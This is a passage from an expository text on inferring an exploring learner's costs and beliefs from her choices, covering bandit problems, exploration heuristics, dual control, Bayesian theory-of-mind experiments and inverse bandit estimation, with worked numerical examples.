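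If the learner makes mistakes, probabilities replace the thresholds. With Boltzmann-rational choice, the chance that she tries the unknown arm first depends on β times the gap between the two totals. For c between 0 and 1/6, the gap is 1/12 − 3c/2. With β = 20, she tries the unknown arm first about 84 per cent of the time when c is 0 and 21 per cent when c is 0.1.

More pulls make a trial more attractive. With three, the threshold on the first pull rises from 1/18 to 1/11, because a success can now improve two later choices. For bandit problems that go on indefinitely with discounted rewards, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe an exact solution that Gittins published in 1979. Each arm has an index, calculated without reference to the other arms, and the best policy always pulls the arm with the highest index. The index is the best ratio of expected discounted reward to expected discounted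 time that the learner can get by pulling the arm and stopping whenever she likes. The same ratio, without the discounting, gives the two-pull threshold. A learner who pulls the unknown arm once, and again only after a success, averages 5/6 of a success in 1.5 pulls. The ratio is 5/9, which is 1/18 above the known arm's 1/2.

### Simpler rules

An agent may well learn without planning in this way. Exact planning quickly requires too much computation, so engineers and statisticians have proposed several shortcuts. Each shortcut is a possible model of the learner, and an observer who assumes the wrong one can infer the wrong costs.

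Under certainty equivalence, the learner replaces everything she doesn't know with her current best estimate and plans as if it were true. This takes little computation, and Klenske and Hennig note that many adaptive controllers work this way in practice. It does little harm when uncertainty is small or when there are no later choices for information to improve. But she learns only from actions she would have taken anyway. With two pulls, she tries the unknown arm only if c is below 0. Giles and Chan's simulated learners were much like this, since they acted on their current estimates and explored only through noise.

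The puck player in the previous section allowed for her uncertainty about the table, which made her push more gently, but she ignored what she could learn from a push. Control engineers call this cautious control. It is optimal when only one push remains, but when several remain it can prevent the learning that would make caution unnecessary. Suppose her estimate has a mean of 1 and a variance of 100, the distance to the mark is 1, her effort cost is 0.1, and a draught scatters the puck with a variance of 0.1. She pushes with a strength of about 0.01, and seeing the result lowers the variance of her estimate only to 91. A push of strength 1 would have lowered it to 0.1. In the extreme case, a cautious controller neither acts nor learns, which engineers call the turn-off phenomenon. Klenske and Hennig point out that a planner has no reason to probe unless it looks at least two steps ahead.

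Another shortcut is an exploration bonus, which the learner adds to the value of any action she hasn't tried often. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe a version by Kolter and Ng in which the bonus is k/(1 + n), where k sets its size and n is her count for that action, including the count she starts with. She can then plan as if her belief would never change, which is much easier. Kolter and Ng proved that, with a suitable k, the rule very probably does nearly as well as Bayes-optimal planning in all but a limited number of steps. They also proved that, in some environments, a learner whose bonuses shrink this fast may never find the truly best policy.

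Upper confidence bounds are bonuses for bandit problems that need no prior. The learner pulls each arm once, and from then on she pulls the arm with the highest value of

average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of the current pull and n is how often she has pulled that arm. On pull 101, an arm with 10 pulls behind it gets a bonus of about 0.96 and one with 90 pulls gets about 0.32, so she picks the neglected arm unless its average is at least 0.64 lower. The bonus protects her from giving up on the best arm after a run of bad luck. It also keeps her regret low, regret being the reward she loses compared with always taking the best arm. Lai and Robbins showed that even good rules have a regret that grows with the logarithm of the number of pulls, and simple rules of this kind can match that rate.

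In Thompson sampling, the learner draws one possible world at random from her belief, takes the best action for that world, updates her belief on the result, and draws again. She therefore picks each option with the probability, under her current belief, that it is the best. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report excellent results in practice and several industrial uses. They also report a proof by Guha and Munagala that, in two-armed problems, the rule picks the worse arm at most twice as often, on average, as the best possible policy. The proof holds for any number of pulls, so the rule is sensible even for a learner with little time.

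Ortega and Braun (2008), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, derive a more general rule of this type, and warn that an agent must not count its own actions as evidence about its environment. Suppose the visitor draws the world in which the alley is fast, and sets off towards it. An expert would make that choice only if the alley were fast. If she applied Bayes' rule to her own choice as though an expert had made it, she would become certain that the alley was fast before she got there. An observer who simulates her belief about the alley should therefore update it only on the results of her actions, although he can use the actions themselves to learn about her.

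### What an observer would see

The table compares the rules on the two-pull problem, for c between −1/2 and 1/2. The exploration bonus has k = 1/6 and applies only to the unknown arm, since there is nothing left to learn about the other.

| Rule | Tries the unknown arm first | Repeats it after a success | Repeats it after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-adaptive planning | if c < 1/18 | if c < 1/6 | if c < −1/6 |
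| Certainty equivalence | if c < 0 | if c < 1/6 | if c < −1/6 |
| Exploration bonus | if c < 1/18 | if c < 5/24 | if c < −1/8 |
| Thompson sampling | with probability 1/2 − c | with probability 1 − (1/2 + c)² | with probability (1/2 − c)² |

Upper confidence bounds are missing because a learner who follows them pulls each arm once before repeating any. With two arms and two pulls, her choices are the same whatever c is, so an observer learns nothing about her costs from them.

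At this size, a learner with the bonus and a Bayes-adaptive planner make the same first pull. They differ on the second, because the learner still receives the bonus when information is no longer useful. If c is −0.15 and the first pull fails, the planner goes back to the known arm, while the learner pulls the unknown arm again.

Dropping an arm right after a success is also evidence about which rule a learner follows. Under the first three rules, if c is low enough for her to try the unknown arm, it is low enough for her to repeat it after a success. (The threshold of 1/6 matters only if she first tried the arm by mistake or on an experimenter's instruction.) A Thompson sampler with c = 0 drops the arm after a success one time in four. A Boltzmann-rational learner might also drop it, but her errors would not fade with experience, whereas a Thompson sampler's choices become more predictable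 as her belief narrows.

Only some learners take the time remaining into account when deciding whether to explore. A Bayes-adaptive visitor tries the alley on her first morning or not at all. A Thompson sampler with the same belief takes it with probability 0.4 every morning until she has tried it, including the last morning, when what she learns can no longer help her.

Perhaps the cleanest test is to offer information on its own. Suppose a shopkeeper can tell the visitor how long the alley takes. If she asks before her first trip, she expects to spend 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 50 = 38 minutes walking over the ten days, compared with 40.4 if she finds out by trying the alley. A Bayes-adaptive visitor will therefore spend up to 2.4 minutes on asking. A certainty-equivalent visitor won't spend any time on it, and neither will a Thompson sampler, because she plans as if the world she has sampled were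 the true one, which leaves her nothing to ask about. Whether a bonus would make her ask depends on what it rewards.

### Four controllers and a cart

Klenske and Hennig compared four simulated controllers on four small tasks, with 50 runs of each. The first, an oracle, was given the true parameters of the system, so its cost was roughly the lowest achievable. The second used certainty equivalence, and the third added a bonus for reducing uncertainty about the parameters. The fourth used an approximation to dual control that Tse and Bar-Shalom published in 1973.

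In this approximation, the controller first plans a path as if its current estimates were exact, then works out how much extra cost uncertainty would add along that path. A stronger signal now reduces later uncertainty by an amount the controller can predict before seeing the data. Finally, the controller tries different values for the present signal and picks the one with the lowest total cost.

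The first task was a two-step problem much like the one with the puck, and small enough to solve almost exactly by random sampling. The approximation came much closer to that solution than certainty equivalence or the bonus did.

In the second task, a cart stood on a rail with an unknown, varying slope. It had to stay precisely in place for the first few steps. During the loose period that followed, its position didn't matter. It then had to move to one side, back, and to the other side, and errors were heavily penalized. The certainty-equivalent controller had little reason to move early on, so it still had a poor model of the slope when the target began to move. The controller with the bonus explored from the start, when movement was heavily penalized. The dual controller kept still at first, explored aggressively in the loose period, and then steered well. The oracle did nothing in the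 loose period, so an observer who assumed the agent had expert knowledge could explain the dual controller's movements only as noise or a liking for moving.

The third task had two unknown features of the slope, only one of which lay on the cart's route. The bonus gave equal weight to both, so the controller that used it sometimes explored the irrelevant one, while the dual controller ignored that feature. In the fourth task, the controllers assumed that the slope could drift, making old knowledge unreliable. The controller with the bonus kept sending the cart to update knowledge it no longer needed, which greatly increased its cost.

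Average costs were as follows, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Task | Oracle | Certainty equivalence | Certainty equivalence with bonus | Approximate dual control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step problem | 0.67 (0.23) | 0.84 (0.73) | 0.99 (0.92) | 0.77 (0.43) |
| Loose period | 1.75 (0.33) | 2.49 (0.74) | 2.64 (0.37) | 1.96 (0.34) |
| Irrelevant feature | 7.15 (3.85) | 15.72 (5.20) | 20.88 (6.74) | 14.33 (5.40) |
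| Drift | 0.66 (0.51) | 1.76 (0.90) | 84.91 (6.77) | 1.62 (0.56) |

Dual control had the lowest average cost after the oracle in every task, but its lead over certainty equivalence was large compared with the variation between runs only in the task with the loose period. In the other three, 50 runs could easily produce a gap of that size by chance, if we treat the runs as independent. The bonus might also have done better with a different weight. Klenske and Hennig say they chose very simple systems mainly to show how the controllers' behaviour differs, and that difference is more useful to an observer than the difference in cost. He could not reliably tell a certainty-equivalent agent from a dual controller by how well it did, but he could by watching whether the cart moved during the loose period.

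## Inferring costs and beliefs together

Each rule in the previous section predicts what a learner will do from her costs and her belief. An observer who has such a rule can use Bayes' rule to infer her costs from her choices, as he did for the commuter. Here he also needs to know what she believed each time she made a choice. He can't see her beliefs, so he has to reconstruct them from what she saw.

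### Replaying the record

The procedure has six steps.

1. List the candidate explanations. Each one pairs a cost function C with a starting belief b₁, which is what the learner believed when the record began.
2. For each candidate, replay the record to a simulated learner, who sees what the real one saw in the same order.
3. Update the simulated learner's belief after each observation.
4. At each belief, solve the learner's planning problem under C to get the value of every action, including the value of what it would teach her.
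5. Turn the values into probabilities with the Boltzmann-rational model, and write down the probability of the action the real learner took.
6. Multiply these probabilities together and then by the candidate's prior probability, and rescale the results so that they sum to 1 over all candidates.

The likelihood, which comes out of the first half of step 6, is

P(actions | observations, C, b₁) = Π P(aₜ | bₜ, C)

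Here bₜ is the learner's belief at choice t, updated from b₁ by everything she did and saw before then. Because this belief summarises her past, the observer can multiply the probabilities of her individual choices, as he did for an expert. But the same choices in a different order would now lead to different beliefs, and usually to a different likelihood.

The formula leaves out the probability of the observations. Whether a road is jammed doesn't depend on what the learner wants or believes, so that probability is the same for every candidate and cancels in step 6. Economists often keep it, as in Rawat and Rust, where the full likelihood multiplies each choice probability by the probability of the state that followed. Under rational expectations, the agent's beliefs are assumed to match the true probabilities, so whatever happens to her is also evidence about what she believes. A learner's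 starting belief can be badly wrong about her environment, so the observer has to treat the belief and the environment separately.

If the learner is also finding out what she likes, her observations include the rewards she experiences. Those rewards depend on her cost function, so the observer has to replay a different history for each candidate cost function. Giles and Chan's observer did this by feeding a simulated learner the rewards that each candidate would have produced.

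As with an expert, planning takes most of the computation. But the value function V\* for a given cost function covers every belief, so the observer can solve the planning problem once per cost function and reuse the solution for every starting belief and every record.

### The two pulls again

The learner with two arms and two pulls tries the unknown arm, sees it fail, and goes back to the known arm. Suppose the true cost c of pulling the unknown arm is 0 and the arm succeeds 30 per cent of the time. The observer considers three values of c: −0.2 (she enjoys the pull), 0 and 0.1. He gives them equal prior probabilities and sets β to 10. He knows she started out thinking every success rate equally likely. He also assumes that when she looks ahead, she expects to choose the better arm on the second pull, although she may choose the worse one.

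If c = 0, starting with the unknown arm is worth 13/12, or about 1.083, and starting with the known arm is worth 1. The gap is 0.083, so she tries the unknown arm with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.83)), or 0.70. The failure lowers her estimate of its success rate to 1/3, which puts the known arm ahead by 0.167, so she chooses it next with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1.67)), or 0.84. The likelihood of the two choices is 0.70 × 0.84, or about 0.59.

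If c is −0.2, the unknown arm is worth 1.4 as a first choice and the known arm 1.2, so she very probably tries the unknown arm. But she enjoys pulling it so much that it is still slightly better than the known arm after a failure, at 0.533 against 0.5, so her return to the known arm is a little surprising. If c is 0.1, her return is easy to explain, but it is harder to explain why she tried the unknown arm first, when it was worth 0.933 and the known arm 1.

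Another observer assumes she knew all along that the success rate was 0.3. He treats each pull as a separate comparison between 0.3 − c and 0.5.

| Observer's assumption | c | Tries the unknown arm | Then returns to the known arm | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is learning | −0.2 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.368 | 0.29 |
| | 0 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.586 | 0.46 |
| | 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.317 | 0.25 |
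| She knows the rate is 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.62 |
| | 0 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 0.26 |
| | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.045 | 0.11 |

The second observer sees someone who pulled each arm once, which fits best with her having no preference between them. An arm that pays 0.3 on average is as good as one that pays 0.5 only if pulling it is worth an extra 0.2 to her, so he infers a liking that doesn't exist. The first observer can instead suppose that she tried the arm because she might learn something from it, and went back to the other arm because the trial failed.

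Two choices are weak evidence, and they raise the probability only from 0.33 to 0.46. More data of the same kind would make both observers confident. If ten learners with the same costs each tried the arm, failed and went back, the first observer would assign a probability of about 99 per cent to c = 0, and the second would assign more than 99.9 per cent to the liking.

An observer who knows what the learner believes can even benefit from her uncertainty. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) finds that when people make one-off yes-or-no decisions without knowing the facts, their preferences are easier to identify if the decisions are more uncertain. For example, the chance of rain at which someone starts carrying an umbrella shows how she weighs getting wet against carrying it for nothing. An observer couldn't learn this if the forecast chance were always 0 or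 100 per cent, because nearly everyone would then make the same choices, however much they disliked getting wet.

### When the observer missed what she saw

Suppose the observer can see which arm the learner pulls but not whether it pays. He no longer has a single history to replay. He has to replay every history she might have had, and average the results:

P(actions | C, b₁) = Σ Π P(oₜ | past) × P(aₜ | bₜ, C)

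The sum runs over all sequences of observations she might have made. oₜ is what she saw just before choice t, and "past" stands for her earlier actions and observations.

It is easy to put the wrong probabilities into P(oₜ | past). The learner expected the unknown arm to succeed half the time and planned with that rate, but the observer knows that it succeeds 30 per cent of the time and should weight the histories accordingly. If he doesn't know the rate either, he should average over it as another unknown. With c = 0, she returns to the known arm with probability 0.16 after a success and 0.84 after a failure, so her average probability of returning is 0.3 × 0.16 + 0.7 × 0.84, or about 0.64.

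The posteriors for the three values of c are 0.27, 0.46 and 0.27, almost the same as before. He loses little because he can roughly infer the result of the first pull from her return to the known arm. Seeing her return raises his probability that the first pull failed from 70 to 92 per cent.

The number of possible histories doubles with every unseen outcome, so there are more than a million after 20 unseen pulls. But many of them lead to the same belief, and from then on the observer can treat them as one. A learner who keeps counts for a single arm can have only 21 beliefs after 20 pulls, because the order of the successes doesn't affect the counts.

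People seem to reason in a similar way. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) showed 176 volunteers maps of a person's route between three food carts. The volunteers knew how the person ranked the three carts and that either of the top two might be closed, but not where any of the carts were. On one map the person looks into the north spot, walks to the west spot, then returns to eat at the north one. Most volunteers concluded that the second-best cart was in the north, the favourite in the west and the worst in the east. The favourite must have been closed, or the person would have eaten there. If the worst cart had been in the west, the person would have gone on to look for the favourite in the east.

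The model evaluates all 24 combinations of locations and closures, and splits the likelihood into three factors: what the person can see from each place, how that changes the person's belief, and what the person does next. Its answers correlated at 0.91 with the volunteers' average judgements, compared with only 0.63 for a version in which the person already knows where everything is.

### When her starting belief is unknown too

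The observer of the two pulls knew what the learner believed at the start, which real observers seldom do. Suppose instead that he considers three possible starting beliefs about the unknown arm: pessimistic, with counts of one success and three failures; open-minded, with one of each; and optimistic, with three successes and one failure. Combined with the three values of c, these give nine candidates, which he initially treats as equally likely. He again sees the trial, the failure and the return in full, and the candidates then have the following probabilities.

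| Starting belief | c = −0.2 | c = 0 | c = 0.1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic (expects 1/4) | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Open-minded (expects 1/2) | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| Optimistic (expects 3/4) | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Total | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 1 |

The bottom row is close to the prior, so he has learned almost nothing about her costs alone, but he has learned how her likely costs depend on her belief. If she was pessimistic, she probably enjoys pulling the lever, because little else would explain why she tried it. If she was optimistic, she probably dislikes it, because otherwise one failure would not have put her off. He should therefore keep the whole table. If she later mentions that she had expected the lever to pay well, he can discard the other two rows, and the probability that she dislikes it rises from 0.31 to 0.58. Without such a remark, even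 a long record of her choices might not reveal her costs, because different combinations of costs and beliefs can produce the same choices.

Remarks about someone's beliefs also need interpreting. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) takes a step towards explaining how people interpret them. It models people as inferring sets of goals, beliefs and plans that together explain an agent's actions, and uses those inferences to give meaning to statements about what the agent thinks.

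Much of this work goes back to *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011), in which 16 people watched a cartoon of a student leaving his office to find a food truck. He can see the Korean truck, but he walks past it and around a building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and turns back to the Korean one. Most viewers say that he wanted the Mexican truck, which isn't on campus, and had thought it was behind the building.

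In the model, each step costs 1 and the student's reward for eating at each truck takes one of seven values, which makes 343 possible reward functions. The student updates his belief about the parking spots from what is in his line of sight, with a small chance of failing to notice something. The model fitted people's judgements best when the simulated student was both uncertain and learning, with correlations to the average judgement of 0.90 for what he wanted and 0.76 for what he had believed. When the simulated student knew where every truck was, the correlations fell to 0.67 and 0.11. When he had a starting belief that never changed, they were 0.61 and 0.39, because only a strange starting belief could then explain why he turned round.

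In a similar experiment, Baker and colleagues (2017) tested a version of the model in which walking is free. Its inferences matched people's judgements of what the student wanted fairly well (a correlation of 0.75) but hardly matched their judgements of what he believed (0.10). A detour is evidence of his expectations only if he would rather walk less. They also tested a simple rule based on the direction of movement, which did as well as the full model on beliefs but much worse on desires. Because the student was a cartoon with no real desires or beliefs, these correlations measure only how closely the inferences agree with people's judgements, not whether they are correct.

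Listing a few possible starting beliefs works for one lever but not for an environment with thousands of states. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer an expert's rewards together with the expert's internal model of the environment, and control the internal model through its prior. The logarithm of the prior is

λ × Σ log P̂(s′ | s, a)

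up to a constant, where P̂ is the internal model and the sum runs over the transitions in the data. If λ is 0, every internal model is equally plausible. A large λ favours models that predict well what really happened. Wei and colleagues explain that some such restriction is needed because the observer can otherwise account for an action in two ways, by giving it a high reward or by making the expert falsely optimistic about where it leads.

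Their expert's internal model never changes, and a large λ would be a poor choice for a beginner. The learner with the lever could not have known on her first pull that the arm paid only 30 per cent of the time. For her, it makes more sense to put the prior on the starting belief and let the replay make her beliefs more accurate. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) do infer changing beliefs, along with the rewards and the internal model, for a simulated animal looking for food.

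### Closed doors and temptation

A choice can look odd because of the person's beliefs. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) adds a second reason, that people make plans and then abandon them.

They model this with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of something d days away by 1 + kd. If k is 1, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only $55 to her today. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 today and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so the same person will plan to wait the extra day. When the thirtieth day comes, she takes the $100. A naive agent doesn't predict this change, while a sophisticated agent predicts it and plans around it.

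The agents in the study walk through a small grid of streets to have lunch. The grid has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. Each place gives an immediate reward and a delayed one, so a doughnut can be tempting at the door even for someone who would be better off at the café. Alice takes the shortest route to the café but goes into the second doughnut shop on the way. This is a poor route whatever she wants, because she doesn't reach the café and the first doughnut shop is closer to where she starts. Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the second doughnut shop.

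Each of the observer's candidates now has five parts: the rewards, the starting belief, how noisy the choices are, the size of k, and whether the agent is naive, sophisticated or free of the bias. Evans and colleagues give each part a uniform prior and calculate the posterior exactly on a grid of values.

Suppose first that Alice knows which restaurants are open and that the two doughnut shops are equally good. Then either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must prefer the café, because otherwise she would not have set off towards it. But her preference must be too weak for her to have resisted the doughnuts.

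With Beth, the observer also has to consider what she knew. Suppose the noodle shop lies on her route and is closed. She may have been avoiding the doughnuts, or she may have wanted noodles, found the shop closed and settled for the café. As in the table of starting beliefs, the inference depends on what she believed when she set out. If she was confident that the shop was open, the posterior favours a strong liking for noodles, but if she knew it was closed, the observer learns nothing from her route about her liking for them. A second lunch would help to decide between the explanations. If she had found the noodle shop closed, she would have less reason to walk past it again, whereas if she was avoiding doughnuts, she would still take the long way round.

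In a third scenario, the same agent eats doughnuts on two days and takes the long route to the café on another. The model assigns a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café, although the agent chose it less often. Without time inconsistency, the model infers that the agent prefers doughnuts and can account for the long walk to the café only as noise.

Evans and colleagues compared these results with human judgements in three experiments. In the first, 120 people who knew that the agent was well informed, and had seen it choose the café before, rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. In the second, 71 people wrote their own explanations without knowing what the agents believed. For each route, the three explanations they gave most often also scored highest in the model. False beliefs and simple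 preferences ranked above temptation both in people's explanations and in the model. Temptation scores lower in the model because it produces these routes only when the rewards fall within a narrow range, so on average it makes them less probable.

The third experiment is weaker evidence. Of 50 people who saw the three lunches, 54 per cent thought the agent preferred the café, and Evans and colleagues compare this with the model's 0.59. But 54 per cent of 50 is 27 people, which is hard to distinguish from an even split. The comparison also treats a share of people as if it were a degree of confidence. If everyone had been 59 per cent sure of the café and had picked the likelier answer, all 50 would have picked it. The result does show that many people don't simply count choices, since a count would have favoured doughnuts.

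### How wrong assumptions show

A correct calculation can still give a wrong answer if the observer is wrong about the learner. The next table repeats the two-pull inference, changing one of the observer's assumptions at a time. The learner's real starting belief is open-minded, her β is 10, and she has two pulls and sees each result immediately.

| What the observer assumes | c = −0.2 | c = 0 | c = 0.1 |
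|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| She was pessimistic (1 success, 3 failures) | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| She was optimistic (3 successes, 1 failure) | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| She was open-minded but hard to persuade (10 of each) | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| She plans only one pull ahead | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| She expects a third pull | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| She expects to make mistakes on the second pull | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
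| β is 1 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| β is 50 | 0.13 | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| She learns the results only at the end | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.36 |

The starting belief matters most here. If the observer assumes the wrong one, he will either be confident that she likes the lever or think that she dislikes it, depending on the direction of the error. In a longer record, this error should show up mainly in her early choices, because evidence gradually outweighs her starting belief. Fitting the two halves of the record separately can therefore reveal a wrong assumption about that belief, as well as showing that an agent is learning. How firmly she held the belief matters too. Someone who starts with counts of ten would barely react to one failure, so an observer who assumes those counts has to explain her return to the known arm partly by a dislike of the other one.

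The horizon, meaning how far ahead she plans, determines how much exploration the observer can explain. If he assumes a horizon that is too short, he mistakes her trials for a liking for the arm. If he assumes one that is too long, he overestimates each trial's value to her and may infer a dislike she doesn't have. He will also keep predicting trials near the end of the record that she doesn't make. The effect is small with two pulls but would be larger for the visitor and her alley, since one trial can improve nine later trips.

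β mostly affects how confident he is. At β = 1 nearly everything looks like noise, and the posterior stays at the prior. At β = 50 he is very confident, and in this case he happens to be right. But suppose she had slipped after the failure and pulled the unknown arm again. With β at 10, he would then put 79 per cent on a liking for the lever. With β at 50, he would put more than 99.9 per cent on it, because of a single slip. A sign that β is too high is that one or two choices account for most of the difference between the candidates. Evans and colleagues use agents who expect to make mistakes later as well as now, but in this example that changes the answer very little.

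An observer who is wrong about what the agent could see will misread her reactions. If he thinks she doesn't learn the results until both pulls are over, he can't explain her return by the failure, so he puts more weight on a dislike of the lever. A change in her behaviour just after events she supposedly missed is a sign of this mistake. In continuous tasks, an agent may see events more or less clearly. Straub et al. (2023), in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems*, use an approximate likelihood to estimate the noise in an agent's senses together with its costs.

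The observer may also be wrong about how she interprets what she sees, and this error enters the replay at every step. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study how far it can grow. Their observer infers rewards from people's comparisons of pairs of recorded trajectories rather than from an agent's own choices, but reconstructs beliefs along each trajectory in the same way. One of their motivating examples is a language model that sees only a user's words and clicks, while the user's beliefs and goals stay hidden. They prove that the expected error in the reconstructed belief after t steps is at most

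c_b × (1 − αᵗ) / (1 − α)

where c_b depends on how wrong the observer's model of the environment is. Each step adds an error of up to c_b and shrinks the earlier errors by the factor α. If α is 0.5, the total never exceeds 2c_b.

The proof requires α to be below 1, which requires the hidden state to keep changing in a way that makes its past matter less and less. But a learner is often trying to find out something that never changes, such as the success rate of an arm or how long an alley takes. In that case the formula for α gives at least 1 and the bound doesn't apply. The error may still stay small, but this proof doesn't guarantee it. Zolnouri and Cayci separate the error in the inferred rewards into several parts. Collecting more comparisons shrinks the part due to having few of them, but the part due to wrongly reconstructed beliefs remains.

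## Recovering rewards from exploration in bandit problems

Suppose one arm of a bandit pays 0.7 on average. An expert pulls it every time, whether the other arm pays 0.65 or nothing, so her choices show which arm is better but not by how much. A learner has to try both. If the other arm pays nothing, she notices after a few pulls, but if it pays 0.65, she may need many hundreds. An observer who sees when she gives up on the worse arm can therefore estimate how much worse it is without seeing any rewards.

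Russell asked in 1998 whether an observer could work out an agent's rewards during learning rather than after it. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, show that for some bandit learners he can. In their version of the inverse bandit problem, the observer sees which arm the learner pulls at each step and has to estimate the average reward of every arm. He knows the algorithm she follows, including its settings. He also knows what the best arm pays, because adding the same amount to every arm would not change her choices. (Without that number he can still estimate the gaps between the arms.)

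Nobody knows a person's algorithm in this way. But laboratories often use a standard bandit algorithm to choose their next experiment, and an outsider who sees only the list of experiments may want to know how well each option did.

### When a learner gives up on an arm

The simplest case is arm elimination. The learner pulls every remaining arm once per round, and drops an arm for good once its average reward is at least

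2 × √(2 ln T / n)

below the best average. Here T is the total number of pulls she will make and n is how often she has pulled each remaining arm. The threshold falls as n grows because her averages become more reliable.

Suppose T is 10,000 and she drops the worse of two arms after pulling each 400 times. The threshold was then 0.429. One round earlier, when she kept the arm, it was 0.430. So her two averages were about 0.43 apart when she dropped it, and the observer uses this as his estimate of the gap. He would have estimated 0.86 if she had dropped the arm after 100 rounds, and 0.27 after 1,000.

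The observer now knows the difference between her averages to within about 0.005, but those averages are subject to chance. If each pull gives a reward of either 1 or 0, the difference between two averages of 400 pulls typically differs from the true gap by about 0.03. She therefore shares nearly all of his error in estimating the true gap, even though she saw the rewards and he didn't.

A learner who follows upper confidence bounds never drops an arm completely, but the same reasoning works. In the version that Guo and colleagues use, she adds a bonus of √(2 ln T / n) to each arm's average. She pulls the worse arm only when the difference between the averages is smaller than the difference between the bonuses, and goes back to the better arm when it is larger. The observer estimates the gap as the difference between the bonuses the last time she switched back to the better arm. If the worse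 arm had 100 pulls by then and the better one 9,800, the bonuses were 0.429 and 0.043, so the estimated gap is about 0.39.

In both examples the observer needs to know the algorithm. An arm that a learner has pulled 100 times out of 10,000 is 0.86 worse than the best if she uses arm elimination and 0.39 worse if she uses upper confidence bounds. Guo and colleagues considered an estimator that uses only the number of pulls and works for any learner with good regret. It can rank the arms, but theory predicts the number of pulls only up to a constant factor, so the estimated gaps can stay wrong by a constant factor no matter how long the record is.

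If the observer knows the algorithm but not the constant in its exploration bonus, he can still recover the gaps up to a common scale. For example, he could tell that one arm falls twice as far short of the best arm as another does.

Some learners reveal nothing about the gaps even to an observer who knows exactly how they work. A learner might pull arms at random for a fixed number of rounds and then stick with whichever has the highest average reward. Her regret per pull still goes to zero as T grows, but how long she explores doesn't depend on what she finds, so the observer learns only which arm she settled on.

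### Learners who explore more reveal more

Guo and colleagues prove a limit on what any observer can achieve, whatever the learner's algorithm. If N is the number of times she pulls a worse arm, the expected error in that arm's estimated reward is at least

(1/16) × min(1/√E[N], 1)

in the harder of two very similar bandit problems. The proof covers arms that pay 1 or 0 and have averages between 1/4 and 3/4. It relies on the fact that even someone who saw every reward would need many pulls to tell the two problems apart.

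The number itself is not demanding. For 100 pulls the limit is about 0.006, while the average of 100 such rewards typically misses the true value by about 0.04. How the limit changes with N is more important, because it implies that halving the error takes at least about four times as many pulls of the worse arm. Guo and colleagues prove that their two estimators come close to this rate, with an expected error of at most

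C × √(ln(E[N]√K) / E[N])

for K arms and some constant C. The rate is nearly the same as for someone who saw the rewards and averaged them.

This creates a conflict between the learner's interests and the observer's. A learner with low regret quickly stops pulling bad arms, so N stays small. With the bonus above, N grows roughly in proportion to ln T. Extending the record from a thousand pulls to a million only doubles ln T, which lowers the limit on the observer's error by 29 per cent.

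To study learners who explore more, Guo and colleagues replaced ln T in the bonus with (Tᵅ − 1)/α, where a larger α means more exploration. When α is 0.25, the same extension of the record lowers the limit by about 61 per cent. But by the millionth pull, this learner has pulled the worse arm roughly nine times as often as the ordinary learner, and has lost about nine times as much reward.

In simulations with two arms with mean rewards of 1 and 0.5, the observer's squared error was almost exactly inversely proportional to the learner's regret. With four arms with mean rewards of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, the observer's estimates were worst for the worst arm, because the learner had abandoned it soonest and an observer gets the least information about options that a learner clearly rejects.

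Guo and colleagues also applied the method to battery charging. Each arm was a charging protocol, its reward was the battery's expected lifetime, and the learner was an upper-confidence algorithm searching for the best protocol. With 20 protocols at high temperature, the observer's estimates improved as the record got longer. Guo and colleagues also compared the estimates for one protocol in two temperature ranges where it had a similar lifetime. The estimate was more accurate at low temperature, where the best protocol lasted only slightly longer and the learner had kept trying both. The lifetimes came from a mixture of real data and physical simulation, but the learner was a program whose rule the observer knew. Guo and colleagues point out that people are known to randomise their choices, and leave randomised learners to future work.

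### Recovering what the learner believes

Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, study learners who randomise. They estimate what the learner believes each arm's reward to be at each point in the record, whereas Guo and colleagues estimated the true rewards. An unlucky learner may underrate a good arm for a long time, and her estimate, rather than the true reward, explains and predicts her choices.

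They start with a learner who picks arm a with probability

q_a = v((μ_a − κ) / σ_a)

Here μ_a is her current estimate of the arm's average reward, and σ_a is the standard deviation of her belief about it. The function v rises from 0 to 1, like the normal distribution function, and κ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rule approximates Thompson sampling and is easier to reverse.

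To reverse it, the observer applies the inverse of v to each probability and multiplies by the spread, which gives μ_a − κ. He doesn't know κ, but it is the same for every arm and cancels when he subtracts one arm from another:

gap = σ_ref v⁻¹(q_ref) − σ_a v⁻¹(q_a)

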